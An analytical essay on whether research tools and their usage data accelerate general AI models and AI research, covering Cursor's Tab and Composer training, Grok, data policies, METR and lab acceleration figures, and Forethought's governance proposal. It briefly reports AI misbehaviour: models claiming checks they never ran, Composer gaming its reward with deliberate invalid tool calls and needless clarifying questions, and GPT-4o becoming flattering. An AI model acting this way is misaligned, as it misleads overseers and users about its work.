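Some parts of a research tool can't be trained into a model's weights, or would stop working if they were. For example, a drug company's unpublished trial results aren't in a general model's training data. The company could train a private model on them, but the model might state a result incorrectly, and removing a document later would be difficult. If the tool retrieves the documents instead, the company can delete a file or limit who sees it.

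Permissions have to be enforced outside the model because their purpose is to limit what the model can do. A model may learn to ask before it sends an email or deletes a file, but it can fail to ask. Software that blocks the email until a person approves it works even then. In April 2026, Anthropic advised giving such actions their own tools, especially when they are hard to reverse, so that the scaffold can recognise them and wait for the user to confirm.

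The judgement of whether a command is safe can also move into a model. In one mode of Claude Code, a second Claude model, separate from the one doing the work, reads each command and decides whether it is safe to run. Anthropic recommends this mode only for tasks where the user trusts the general direction of the work.

A model can list the papers it read, but some models have reported checks that they never did. A log made by the software shows which files the model actually opened. Software also has to enforce cost limits, because they depend on facts outside the model, such as a university's budget. A model can learn to work economically, but its training can't include the $20 limit for a particular review.

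| Part of a research tool | Can training take it over? |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in steps | Largely, in current models |
| Choosing searches and deciding when to stop | Largely, though models still differ |
| Planning | Partly, with outside help on large projects |
| Checking its own work | Partly, and a separate checker is still better on hard tasks |
| Voting over several runs | No, since it needs separate runs |
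| Private documents | Not without losing control over them |
| Permissions and cost limits | No, although a model can learn to respect them |
| Records of what the tool did | No, although a model can learn to report honestly |

Critics regard the skills near the top of the table as general, and these are also the easiest to train into a model. The items near the bottom are useful to a research group but wouldn't make the next general model more capable. A tool built around them therefore fits the development claim much better than one built around a clever way of reasoning.

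### Whether public techniques speed up general models

If developers would have found a public technique in time anyway, keeping it secret would not have slowed general progress, so the technique does not count against the development claim.

There is some evidence that public prompting work influenced training. STaR appeared two months after the first paper on chain-of-thought prompting and took its 10 example questions on everyday life from that paper, with minor edits to the reasoning. Prompting is also an easy way to find out what is worth training. Kojima recommended exploring what prompts could draw out of a model before building training sets. R1-Zero wasn't a completely independent discovery either. DeepSeek already knew that reasoning before answering was useful and rewarded the model for putting its reasoning in a set format, and the model had probably seen many worked solutions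 in its training text.

The evidence on the other side is at least as good. Zelikman and colleagues cite earlier research that trained models on written-out reasoning, including a 2021 project that taught models to do long addition on a "scratchpad". In October 2021, before the chain-of-thought paper, OpenAI released thousands of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. WebGPT, also a trained system, came before the ReAct prompt. AI companies were already working on these behaviours, and R1-Zero shows that reward alone can produce a great deal of reasoning in a strong enough model.

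STaR was public for two and a half years before o1-preview appeared, which also suggests that ideas were not the main constraint. Developers probably needed stronger starting models and better ways to run reinforcement learning on a large scale. The evidence that Medprompt influenced o1 is even weaker. One Medprompt author worked at OpenAI, but nothing published shows that OpenAI used the technique to train o1.

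Public prompting research probably brought reasoning models forward by months rather than years, mainly by showing developers what to train for. This is a guess, since we can't observe what would have happened without the papers. The rereading example suggests why the effect could be modest. If a model already does something useful in 5% of its runs, rewarding that behavior will eventually make it common, and a scaffold only speeds up the process.

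All three cases involve people who worked at or with large AI companies, so they are weaker evidence of what happens when a small company improves a research tool. How useful a technique is matters more than who developed it. A method that helps with almost every task would improve a general model the most, but large developers also have the strongest reason to look for such a method, so keeping it secret would probably not delay them much. Secrecy might delay them longer if the method trained judgement on questions without checkable answers, since even Leike's team at Anthropic has made little progress on that problem.

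## Usage data from research tools as training material

A scaffold's transcripts show what a model did. Once people use the research tool, its records also show what they thought of the results. Suppose a doctor asks for a table of iron trials. The tool can record the question, its searches and the papers it found. It can also record that the doctor deleted two trials, changed a dose, left the other rows alone, and then searched for side effects.

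Such usage data are valuable because most research tasks have no answer key. No program can work out whether a trial belongs in a particular review, but the data record the doctor's decision. The alternative is to pay experts for their judgement, but TASTE, the benchmark of research proposals, ended up with only 92 usable pairs.

| What the doctor does | What a developer could learn from it | How it could mislead |
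|---|---|---|
| Keeps a row | The row looked acceptable | The doctor may not have checked it |
| Deletes a trial | The trial doesn't belong in this review | It may only have been a duplicate |
| Changes a dose | Which dose was wrong, and the right one | The doctor may have converted the units |
| Searches again | The first answer left something out | The doctor may have moved on to a new question |

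An edit is usually more useful for training than a deletion because it includes a better answer. Neither includes a reason unless the doctor types one.

### Four routes into a model

The most direct approach is to train on the transcripts, replacing the model's mistakes with the doctor's corrections. The calculation is the same as for training on a scaffold's successful runs, except that a person decides what counts as success.

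A developer can also use people's choices to train a second model, called a *reward model*, which gives every answer a number r. The usual formula for the probability that a user prefers answer A to answer B is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A's number is 2 higher than B's, the formula gives A an 88% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit users' choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the main model to write answers with a high r. The reward model can grade millions of answers that no user has seen, but the main model may also learn to write answers that the reward model overrates.

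In the third route, the developer skips the reward model and uses each live reaction from users as the reward. The model's weights then change in response to what they did a few hours earlier.

In the fourth route, a developer turns a user's real request into a task with a set of tools and a grader, and any model can then be trained on it. This requires only the request, so the research tool's maker could delete every record of what users accepted or edited and still have useful training material.

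### Cursor's code-completion model

Cursor makes an AI code editor. As a programmer types, a model called Tab predicts the next change, and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept it. Jain (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trained Tab on whether programmers accepted its predictions. At the time, Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day.

Cursor's Tab made too many suggestions that people didn't want. Sometimes even a perfect model couldn't know what the programmer would do next, so it was better to show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had handled this in 2022 with a small separate model that used 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to learn when to show nothing. This is a small example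 of absorption, since a filter that could have stayed outside the model became part of its weights.

Jain illustrates the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, so Tab should show it, while one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so Tab should show nothing. The threshold here is 25%, and a developer can set any threshold t by giving a reward of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection. Cursor's actual reward was more complicated and also accounted for the size of each suggestion and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

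To turn rewards into new weights, Cursor used a *policy gradient*:

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) · ∇ log p_θ(a | s)]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is what Tab did, R is the reward, and J is the average reward, which training is meant to raise. The term ∇ log p_θ(a | s) is the change in the weights that would make Tab more likely to do the same thing again. Training moves the weights in that direction if the reward is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

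The average in the formula is over actions by the current model. After each update, the reactions already collected are to the previous model's actions, so Cursor has to release the new version to collect more. In September 2025 this took one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If, hypothetically, users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and the number of unwanted suggestions would fall from 70 to 49. Tab therefore seems to have learned mainly when not to make a suggestion, rather than how to write better code.

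Users' reactions to suggestions are ambiguous. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method that records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A programmer who stops to answer the phone is therefore recorded as rejecting the suggestion.

### Live training of agents

By March 2026, Cursor was training its agent model, Composer, in a similar way. An agent edits several files and runs commands, so its users react to a longer piece of work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, converts them into rewards and updates the weights. It then runs benchmarks to check whether the new version has unexpectedly become worse, and releases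 it if the results are good.

Coding agents normally train in simulated environments. Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and training on live usage removes the need to simulate either. In a test that gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are modest for so much data, and the signal is so noisy that training needs large batches to make any progress.

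Composer also learned two ways to get a better reward without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, such as a badly formed command to read a file, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

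### What a research tool could copy

The threshold would also work well for a literature tool, which could show a claim only if the doctor is at least 95% likely to accept it. Training would give a reward of 0.05 for an accepted claim and −0.95 for a rejected one. Defenders of separability could cite such training as support. In Ren and colleagues' data, how well a chat model's confidence matched its accuracy was only weakly related to its general capability, so the training might improve a research tool a lot and a general model only a little. But the tool would learn to predict what doctors accept, which isn't always what is true.

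Just as Cursor measures whether an edit stays in the code, a research tool could check whether an extracted dose still appears in the published review, after a second reviewer and a journal have looked at it. That would be a far better signal than a click, but it might arrive a year later, and only if the reviewers shared their final table.

A research tool would have much less data than Tab. If each of Elicit's 200,000 users in 2023 had asked ten questions a month, an invented figure, Elicit would have received 2 million questions a month. Tab handled that many requests in about seven minutes. Even if every question produced a table of 200 cells and the user reacted to each cell, Elicit would have collected only as many reactions in a month as Tab did in a day.

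This is less of a problem for measuring improvement than for training. By the usual statistical standards, a company needs about 39,000 independent reactions to each of two versions to detect a rise from 50% to 51% in the share of claims that users keep. A popular research tool could collect that many, though reactions to cells in the same table aren't independent.

Errors in research are also harder to see than errors in code. A programmer often learns within minutes that a suggestion doesn't work, because the program crashes. A doctor who accepts a wrong sample size may never find out, and training on the record of that acceptance will then reward the error. A tool rewarded for claims that nobody corrects could learn to write vague ones. Like Composer's unnecessary questions, a claim such as "Iron may help some women" is hard to correct and not much use.

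Users may reward a model for agreeing with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become far too flattering. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. A researcher with a favourite hypothesis could similarly train a literature tool to agree with them by keeping the trials that support the hypothesis and deleting the others. To tell good judgement from wishful thinking, the tool's maker would need another signal, such as checks by a second expert who doesn't know what the researcher chose.

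Live data could also make a model more specialised. Jackson and colleagues are looking at ways to adapt Composer to particular organisations or kinds of work, since the reactions come from a specific group of people. A research tool's users are an even more specific group, so training on their reactions might produce the narrowly specialised model that defenders want, as long as nobody also used the data to train a general model.

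### Who may train on the data

Whether a general model can learn from research use depends heavily on which account the researcher uses. OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless users opt out. Its *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that shared content makes models better at solving the user's own problems and helps improve "their general capabilities and safety". OpenAI therefore expects usage data to have the kind of general benefit that critics predict. A literature review done in a personal ChatGPT account can contribute to the next general model without the use of a separate research tool.

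Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions from personal accounts if the user allows it. According to the consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, this data can include the whole conversation, but not the raw contents of a connected service such as Google Drive, unless the user copies them into the chat. Anthropic doesn't use incognito chats to improve its models. But if a user presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it.

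A user who changes their mind can stop future training on their data, but according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, the data will remain in models that have finished training and in training that has already started.

Business customers have more protection. According to OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*, the company doesn't train by default on content from business, education and healthcare workspaces or from the API (the service through which other companies' software calls the model). Organisations can choose to share their content. The business version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar default, with an exception for feedback that customers send. Customers can also opt in through Anthropic's Development Partner Program.

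When a small company builds a research tool on a large company's model, these terms determine whether the large company can train on the tool's usage data. If the tool calls Claude through the API, the small company is Anthropic's customer, and the doctor is the small company's user. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar Anthropic from training models on anything the customer or its users submit, or on the responses. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* leaves the small company in control of its users' personal data. So by default, the developer of the general model cannot train on the doctor's corrections.

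The small company can keep the records but can use them only in limited ways. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its services to train competing models. OpenAI's business agreement has a similar rule for model outputs, with some exceptions. The doctor's deletions and corrections are the doctor's own work, but a transcript that also includes the model's draft may fall under these rules.

A tool can still pass on a great deal of usage data if its maker opts in, trains its own model, or joins a company that trains one. Cursor trained its own model and also joined such a company. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, it built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot AI model whose weights anyone can download. Cursor could therefore train on its users' reactions without help from the companies whose models it also offered.

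### From a coding tool to a general model

In April 2026, Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the general-purpose Grok models. They released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes it as the first model the company had built for more than software engineering. Its training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor that record how people and agents work with code and software tools. In August, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company.

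This resembles the invented case of the medical-review company that sells its corrected drafts to a model developer. Records from a specialised tool were used to train a new general model, alongside other material that included research papers, science problems and office work. A user who tried Cursor in 2024 because it was a good code editor could not have known this would happen.

Cursor's data policy in the summer of 2026 included a promise not to train on the data of anyone who had switched on its Privacy Mode, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' policies. Keeping such a promise requires software that separates the data correctly. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports on a potential problem that Cursor's engineers discovered while developing a personal AI agent for SpaceX. The investigation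 shows why a change of owner worries people who rely on such a promise, though it doesn't prove that any data leaked.

Other AI companies have reason to worry too. The market research firm IDC (2026) points out that Cursor handles many of OpenAI's outputs on difficult programming tasks, which would be useful for training Grok. IDC adds that nobody has accused Cursor of misusing OpenAI's models.

The next model, Grok 4.6, had further training on anonymised records of work in Cursor, which SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) says was meant to improve coding and agent work. The card allows a rough comparison between the two models at the same level of reasoning effort. These are some of the results:

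| Benchmark | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks like those of Cursor's users | 66.7% | 69.9% |
| Long programming tasks (DeepSWE) | 54.0% | 65.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 15.7% | 26.0% |
| Banking, consulting and corporate law | 47.1% | 57.5% |
| Legal casework | 12.9% | 15.8% |
| Computer-aided design (CADGenBench) | 33.2% | 40.9% |

The average gain was 5.9 points across the card's six programming benchmarks and 5.2 points across six benchmarks of professional work and engineering design. With programming as the target, the differential ratio is about 1.1, so the improvement was almost entirely general.

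Cursor's data should not be credited with all of this. Grok 4.5 had already trained on such data, so the comparison lacks a model without it. SpaceXAI also trained Grok 4.6 for longer, improved its training method, and added text written by other models and reinforcement learning on office work. Scores on tasks like those of Cursor's users rose by only 3.2 points, less than scores on several tasks unrelated to Cursor. Testing the development claim would require training the same general model with and without a tool's usage data, and no such experiment has been published.

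Training on usage data from a specialised tool could still plausibly improve a model's general abilities. SpaceXAI argues that Grok's abilities in office work, research and design depend on coding, because an agent needs to read, write and run code to use almost any digital tool. If this is right, records of programmers at work are among the most broadly useful data a specialised tool could collect. Corrections to a table of iron trials would probably help with fewer other tasks, except where they teach a model to reread its sources.

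"Trillions of tokens" is also a poor measure of how much human judgement the data contain. A token of a user's existing code counts the same as a token of a complaint about the agent's work, and there is probably far more code than complaint. Outsiders can't find out the proportions. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of a general-purpose model has to publish a summary of its training content. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) confirms that the company used data from user interactions, from its other products and from AI models. But the summary form has only three options for the amount of text, and the largest is "more than 10 trillions tokens".

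### Research requests as benchmarks and training tasks

Real requests to a research tool can influence a model by becoming benchmark problems, even if the tool's maker never trains a model. Many of the problems in AstaBench, a suite of research benchmarks, come from requests to Asta, Ai2's own research tool. These problems are in the literature part of the suite, which includes finding papers and writing long answers. Bragg and colleagues used real requests so that a high score would mean an agent could do what researchers actually ask for. They note that technology companies usually keep such data to themselves.

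Ai2 says that General Reasoning, a reinforcement-learning infrastructure company, has turned a different part of AstaBench, SUPER-Expert, into a training environment on its OpenReward platform. In SUPER-Expert, an agent has to set up and run machine-learning experiments from published papers, so the problems come from the literature and not from Asta's users.

SUPER-Expert suits training because ordinary code can score the results. Long literature answers need another language model to grade them against a rubric, which is slower and easier to fool. DR Tulu's training shows that this kind of grading can work, so a developer could technically turn tasks based on Asta's requests into training environments too. SUPER-Expert has only 45 test problems and 50 development problems, so its main value to a developer may be as a pattern for writing thousands of similar ones.

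Training on a benchmark also spoils it as a test. Cursor left its benchmark out of the results for Grok 4.5 because the training data had accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's code, which gave the model an unfair advantage. A research group that wants to use its requests to measure progress without contributing to it would have to keep the problems private.

Developers can make many training tasks without usage data. For Grok 4.5, engineers described a problem and how to verify a solution, and large groups of agents then built and tested the environment. Cursor estimates that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers several months to build. DR Tulu also became good at writing long reports without learning from its own users' reactions.

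Withholding a research tool's records would probably slow a large developer very little on tasks that a program can check. The records are harder to replace when they show experts disagreeing with a plausible answer, as when a doctor deletes a trial that fits every written criterion. These cases can also teach a general model the most about judgement, so a toolmaker that wants to keep its gains out of general models has the most reason to guard these records.

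## Whether better research tools speed up AI research itself

Engineers at AI companies can use a research tool even if its maker deletes all its usage data and no AI company copies its scaffold. The effects claim, that a tool doesn't speed up AI research, can therefore be false when the other claims are true.

### A question to Ought in 2022

In 2022, Ought posted a summary of its plans for Elicit on the Effective Altruism Forum. A reader asked whether Ought worried about speeding up capabilities research (work that makes AI models more capable), and speeding it up more than safety research. The reader also doubted that Ought could control this, because others could easily copy a public product.

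Ought accepted that Elicit would contribute something to AI capabilities, but expected two benefits to matter more: more and better thinking about existential risks, and a shift in machine learning towards process-based systems. It also pointed out that the harm from advancing capabilities could be large only if Elicit were very useful, in which case it would be very useful to safety researchers too.

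With its unstated steps filled in, the reply is roughly this:

1. Elicit can speed up capabilities research a lot only if it is very useful for research.
2. A tool that useful would speed up safety research at least as much.
3. If safety research speeds up at least as much as capabilities research, the world is no less safe.
4. Therefore a large effect on capabilities is no reason to avoid building Elicit.

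The first premise is hard to dispute. Whether the other two are true depends on who uses the tool, what they use it for, and what else has to happen before powerful AI arrives.

### Equal speed-ups and calendar time

Suppose that, at today's speed, researchers would take 12 years to build a dangerous kind of AI and 10 years to find a reliable way to control it, while governments would take 8 years to negotiate and ratify a treaty on its use. (These numbers are invented.) The treaty would come first, then the control method, then the AI.

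Now suppose a tool doubles the speed of all research. The control method arrives in year 5 and the AI in year 6, still in that order. But the treaty still takes 8 years, so it now arrives two years after the AI. The gap between the control method and the AI has also shrunk from two years to one, which is too short if companies need 18 months to put the method into practice.

In general, a discovery that is C years away at today's speed arrives after C/k years if research becomes k times as fast. A process that takes L years whatever the tools will finish first only if

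k < C / L

Here the limit is 12/8, so the treaty comes too late if research speeds up by more than 50%.

Legislation and institution-building have the same problem as the treaty. Critics of safety projects that might speed up AI say that campaigns for a pause and fundraising for new alignment research have it too. Anthropic has made a similar observation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company wrote that even AI that designs its own successors couldn't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates or learn what a drug does over decades of use.

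The time that political processes take isn't completely fixed. A good research tool could help diplomats draft a treaty or find terms both sides would accept, and governments sometimes act faster when a danger becomes obvious. Ought hoped that cheap, good reasoning would help less careful people notice the unintended consequences of their actions. The reader was still uneasy, because important actors rarely seem to care enough even about risks they can predict fairly well, such as pandemics. A tool can shorten the analysis behind a law without making legislators more willing to pass it.

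The third premise is therefore false if safety depends on anything slower than research. Someone who thinks safety depends almost entirely on technical alignment work can still accept the premise, though they should worry about the shorter gap.

### Unequal speed-ups

If a tool halves the time people spend on a share *a* of their work, they become 1/(1 − *a*/2) times as fast. Suppose a conceptual safety researcher spends 40% of their time on literature and an engineer training models spends 10%. A literature tool that halves this time makes the researcher 1.25 times as fast and the engineer 1.05 times as fast. A coding agent might speed up the engineer more than the researcher.

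| Situation (all numbers invented) | Treaty | Control method | Dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | Year 8 | Year 10 | Year 12 |
| All research 2 times as fast | Year 8 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
| Literature tool: safety 1.25 times as fast, capabilities 1.05 | Year 8 | Year 8 | Year 11.4 |
| Coding agent: safety 1.25 times as fast, capabilities 2 | Year 8 | Year 8 | Year 6 |

With the literature tool, the AI arrives about seven months sooner and the control method two years sooner, which most people worried about AI would consider a good trade. With the coding agent, the AI arrives before both the treaty and the control method. In this example, the control method comes first only if the speedup in capabilities research is less than 1.2 times the speedup in safety research.

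Unequal uptake can have the same effect even if the tool is equally useful to everyone. Suppose it makes each user twice as fast, and all capabilities researchers use it but only half of safety researchers do. If people work independently, safety research as a whole becomes 1.5 times as fast. The control method then arrives in year 6.7, after the AI. This is a realistic worry because AI companies can afford more of a costly tool than a small charity or a parliamentary research office can.

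### What AI companies report

The best public figures on AI assistance inside a laboratory come from OpenAI's November 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without human help. The table also includes figures from TechRadar's article on the report for three broader categories of work, which may overlap with the narrower tasks.

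| Kind of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

These differences count against the second premise, because a tool can be excellent at one part of research and poor at another. They don't show which side gains more, since safety teams also run experiments and write code.

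OpenAI's researchers value the agents. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. When OpenAI asked what researchers would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. A separate question about staff got a median answer of 40% of the team.

People still supply most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that pre-training researchers credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed two months later, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex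 suggested a change. For both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September, rates each kind of work at the company on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least collaborated, which means it did large parts of a task under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area.

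According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built this index by collecting about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorting them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

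### From completed tasks to faster progress

Neither company's figures measure research output. An agent could monitor every training run perfectly without making the next model better. Part of the rise in OpenAI's success rates may also come from a change in which tasks researchers delegate, as the company warned.

Bottlenecks are another reason for caution. OpenAI's September report said that as agents take over some tasks, the hardest ones to automate take up more of researchers' time and limit progress. Computing power also limits it. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, but this can't mean that research was going four times as fast. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Each researcher was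 also running more experiments than before, but OpenAI's computing power had grown as well.

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI tools. They thought the tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools are much better now, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current agents, but the programmers' mistake is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up.

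METR has since come closer than anyone else to measuring output inside an AI company. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its main result, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The speed-up came mainly from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone.

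Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but stressed that this number is very uncertain. METR's overall estimate of a doubling could also be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check. Outsiders can't assess the reasoning properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers go faster.

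Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Even if researchers worked much faster, AI progress should speed up by less, because experiments still need computing power. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that researchers would have to work about 5 times as fast for the pace of AI progress to double. If that guess and METR's estimate are both about right, the staff's figure is far too high.

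The volume of code is also a poor guide to how much AI research has sped up. Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, concluded from standard economic models that each researcher's effective output had at least doubled. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

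New training methods can also speed up progress without help from AI tools. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so it includes nearly all of that change, but a similar advance in late 2025 could account for part of the later acceleration. Progress at OpenAI looks less dramatic. Its internal index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since late 2024, although the two indexes use different benchmarks.

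AI assistance probably now speeds up AI research considerably, at least at Anthropic. This is strong evidence against the effects claim for general models and coding agents, but much weaker evidence against it for a tool like Elicit. Ought also argued in its reply that it would be surprising if Elicit helped much with AI capabilities compared with tools and organisations explicitly pursuing them, and that argument still holds up. AI companies now have their own agents, including unreleased models, so an outside literature tool adds little to what their engineers can already do. A safety researcher or policy analyst at a university has no access to those unreleased models and is likely to gain more from such a tool.

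### Favouring some kinds of research

A toolmaker can try to influence who benefits by choosing its users. Ought said that it favoured more altruistic people when deciding whom to work with and give access to, and that it monitored use to prevent misuse. It also planned to concentrate on safety researchers, especially those doing conceptual work, but admitted that it was "not doing this very well today". As a nonprofit, Ought did not have to make Elicit a commercial success. The company that took over Elicit in 2023 needs paying customers, and many of them are in the life sciences, so for commercial reasons most of its users work outside AI development. Turning AI companies away would probably achieve little, since they have good substitutes.

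Managers at an AI company decide who gets to use its AI agents. At OpenAI, documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. At Anthropic, safety work received about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development in one week of July, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. Anthropic considers these estimates conservative, and some safety research needs people more than computing power.

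The 12% figure allows a rough test of Leike's argument about equal help, which used 100 people in alignment, 2,000 in capabilities and 2,000 added AI workers. If alignment got 12% of the AI workers instead of half, its labour would grow to 3.4 times its original size, and capabilities labour to 1.9 times. Alignment would still grow faster, but the difference would be much smaller than with an equal split. These headcounts are invented, and computing power is a crude substitute for labour. OpenAI, which has better information, wrote in September that it couldn't assume alignment and safety would keep pace with capabilities.

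A small toolmaker can more easily control which subjects its tool covers. A tool that indexes treaties, court decisions, economics and philosophy but no machine-learning papers would help someone drafting AI legislation but be almost useless to an engineer. Unfortunately, it would also do little for technical safety researchers, who need many of the same papers.

Workflows can also help some kinds of research more than others. A tool could compare how 12 countries define a high-risk AI system, or collect published objections to an argument and show which ones its supporters have answered. Neither would help much with a failed training run. A new technique for reasoning about questions without checkable answers would be riskier, because the difficulty of such reasoning limits both safety and capabilities research. The safest way to favour conceptual and policy work is therefore to build documents,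 interfaces and fixed procedures for it.

### Forethought's proposal

Many proposals for an international AI project would give it control of all training above a certain amount of computing power. Forethought would have governments give the project a narrower monopoly, covering only training runs that exceed the threshold and also aim at AI that could meaningfully automate machine-learning research or chip design, or produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could train other large models, either with permission and oversight or under a law that simply banned the dangerous kind.

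Governments would also fund helpful AI through grants, prizes or advance commitments to buy access, or build it themselves. Forethought's list includes AI for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, teaching decision-makers quickly, and finding agreements between companies or governments. The last two could partly answer the calendar-time argument by helping people negotiate and decide faster. Forethought also expects countries outside the project to have less reason to race if they can use many of its benefits, and notes that a country can gain when its rival has AI that finds mutually beneficial treaties.

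Forethought thinks enforcement is feasible because only a handful of companies can afford such large training runs. Inspectors could audit a model's capabilities during training or work inside the company, and penalties could include prison. Companies would have less reason to cheat because they could still profit from permitted AI. OpenAI's experience suggests that resources move when a company restricts one kind of work. In August, OpenAI limited where researchers could run its Astra model after early signs of dangerous hacking abilities. Computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed. This fits Forethought's hope of redirecting AI research rather than stopping it, although most of OpenAI's substitute work was presumably still capabilities research.

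The hardest part is deciding which models to prohibit. A commenter on the proposal doubted that anyone could draw a clear line around AI that meaningfully automates AI research, and this has become harder now that general models do so much of this work. Forethought had already argued that governments ban financial fraud without being able to specify every form of it. But training a strong general model normally seems to produce skill at AI research, whereas honest banking does not normally produce fraud. Forethought hopes for AI that is superhuman at forecasting or policy, as chess programs are at chess. That depends on the skills claim, which has much less support for broad judgement than for narrow tasks.

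Forethought also worries that someone could fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one. A scaffold might have the same effect without any training. An inspector who tested only the bare model would miss this, so audits would have to include the tools that people are likely to attach to it.
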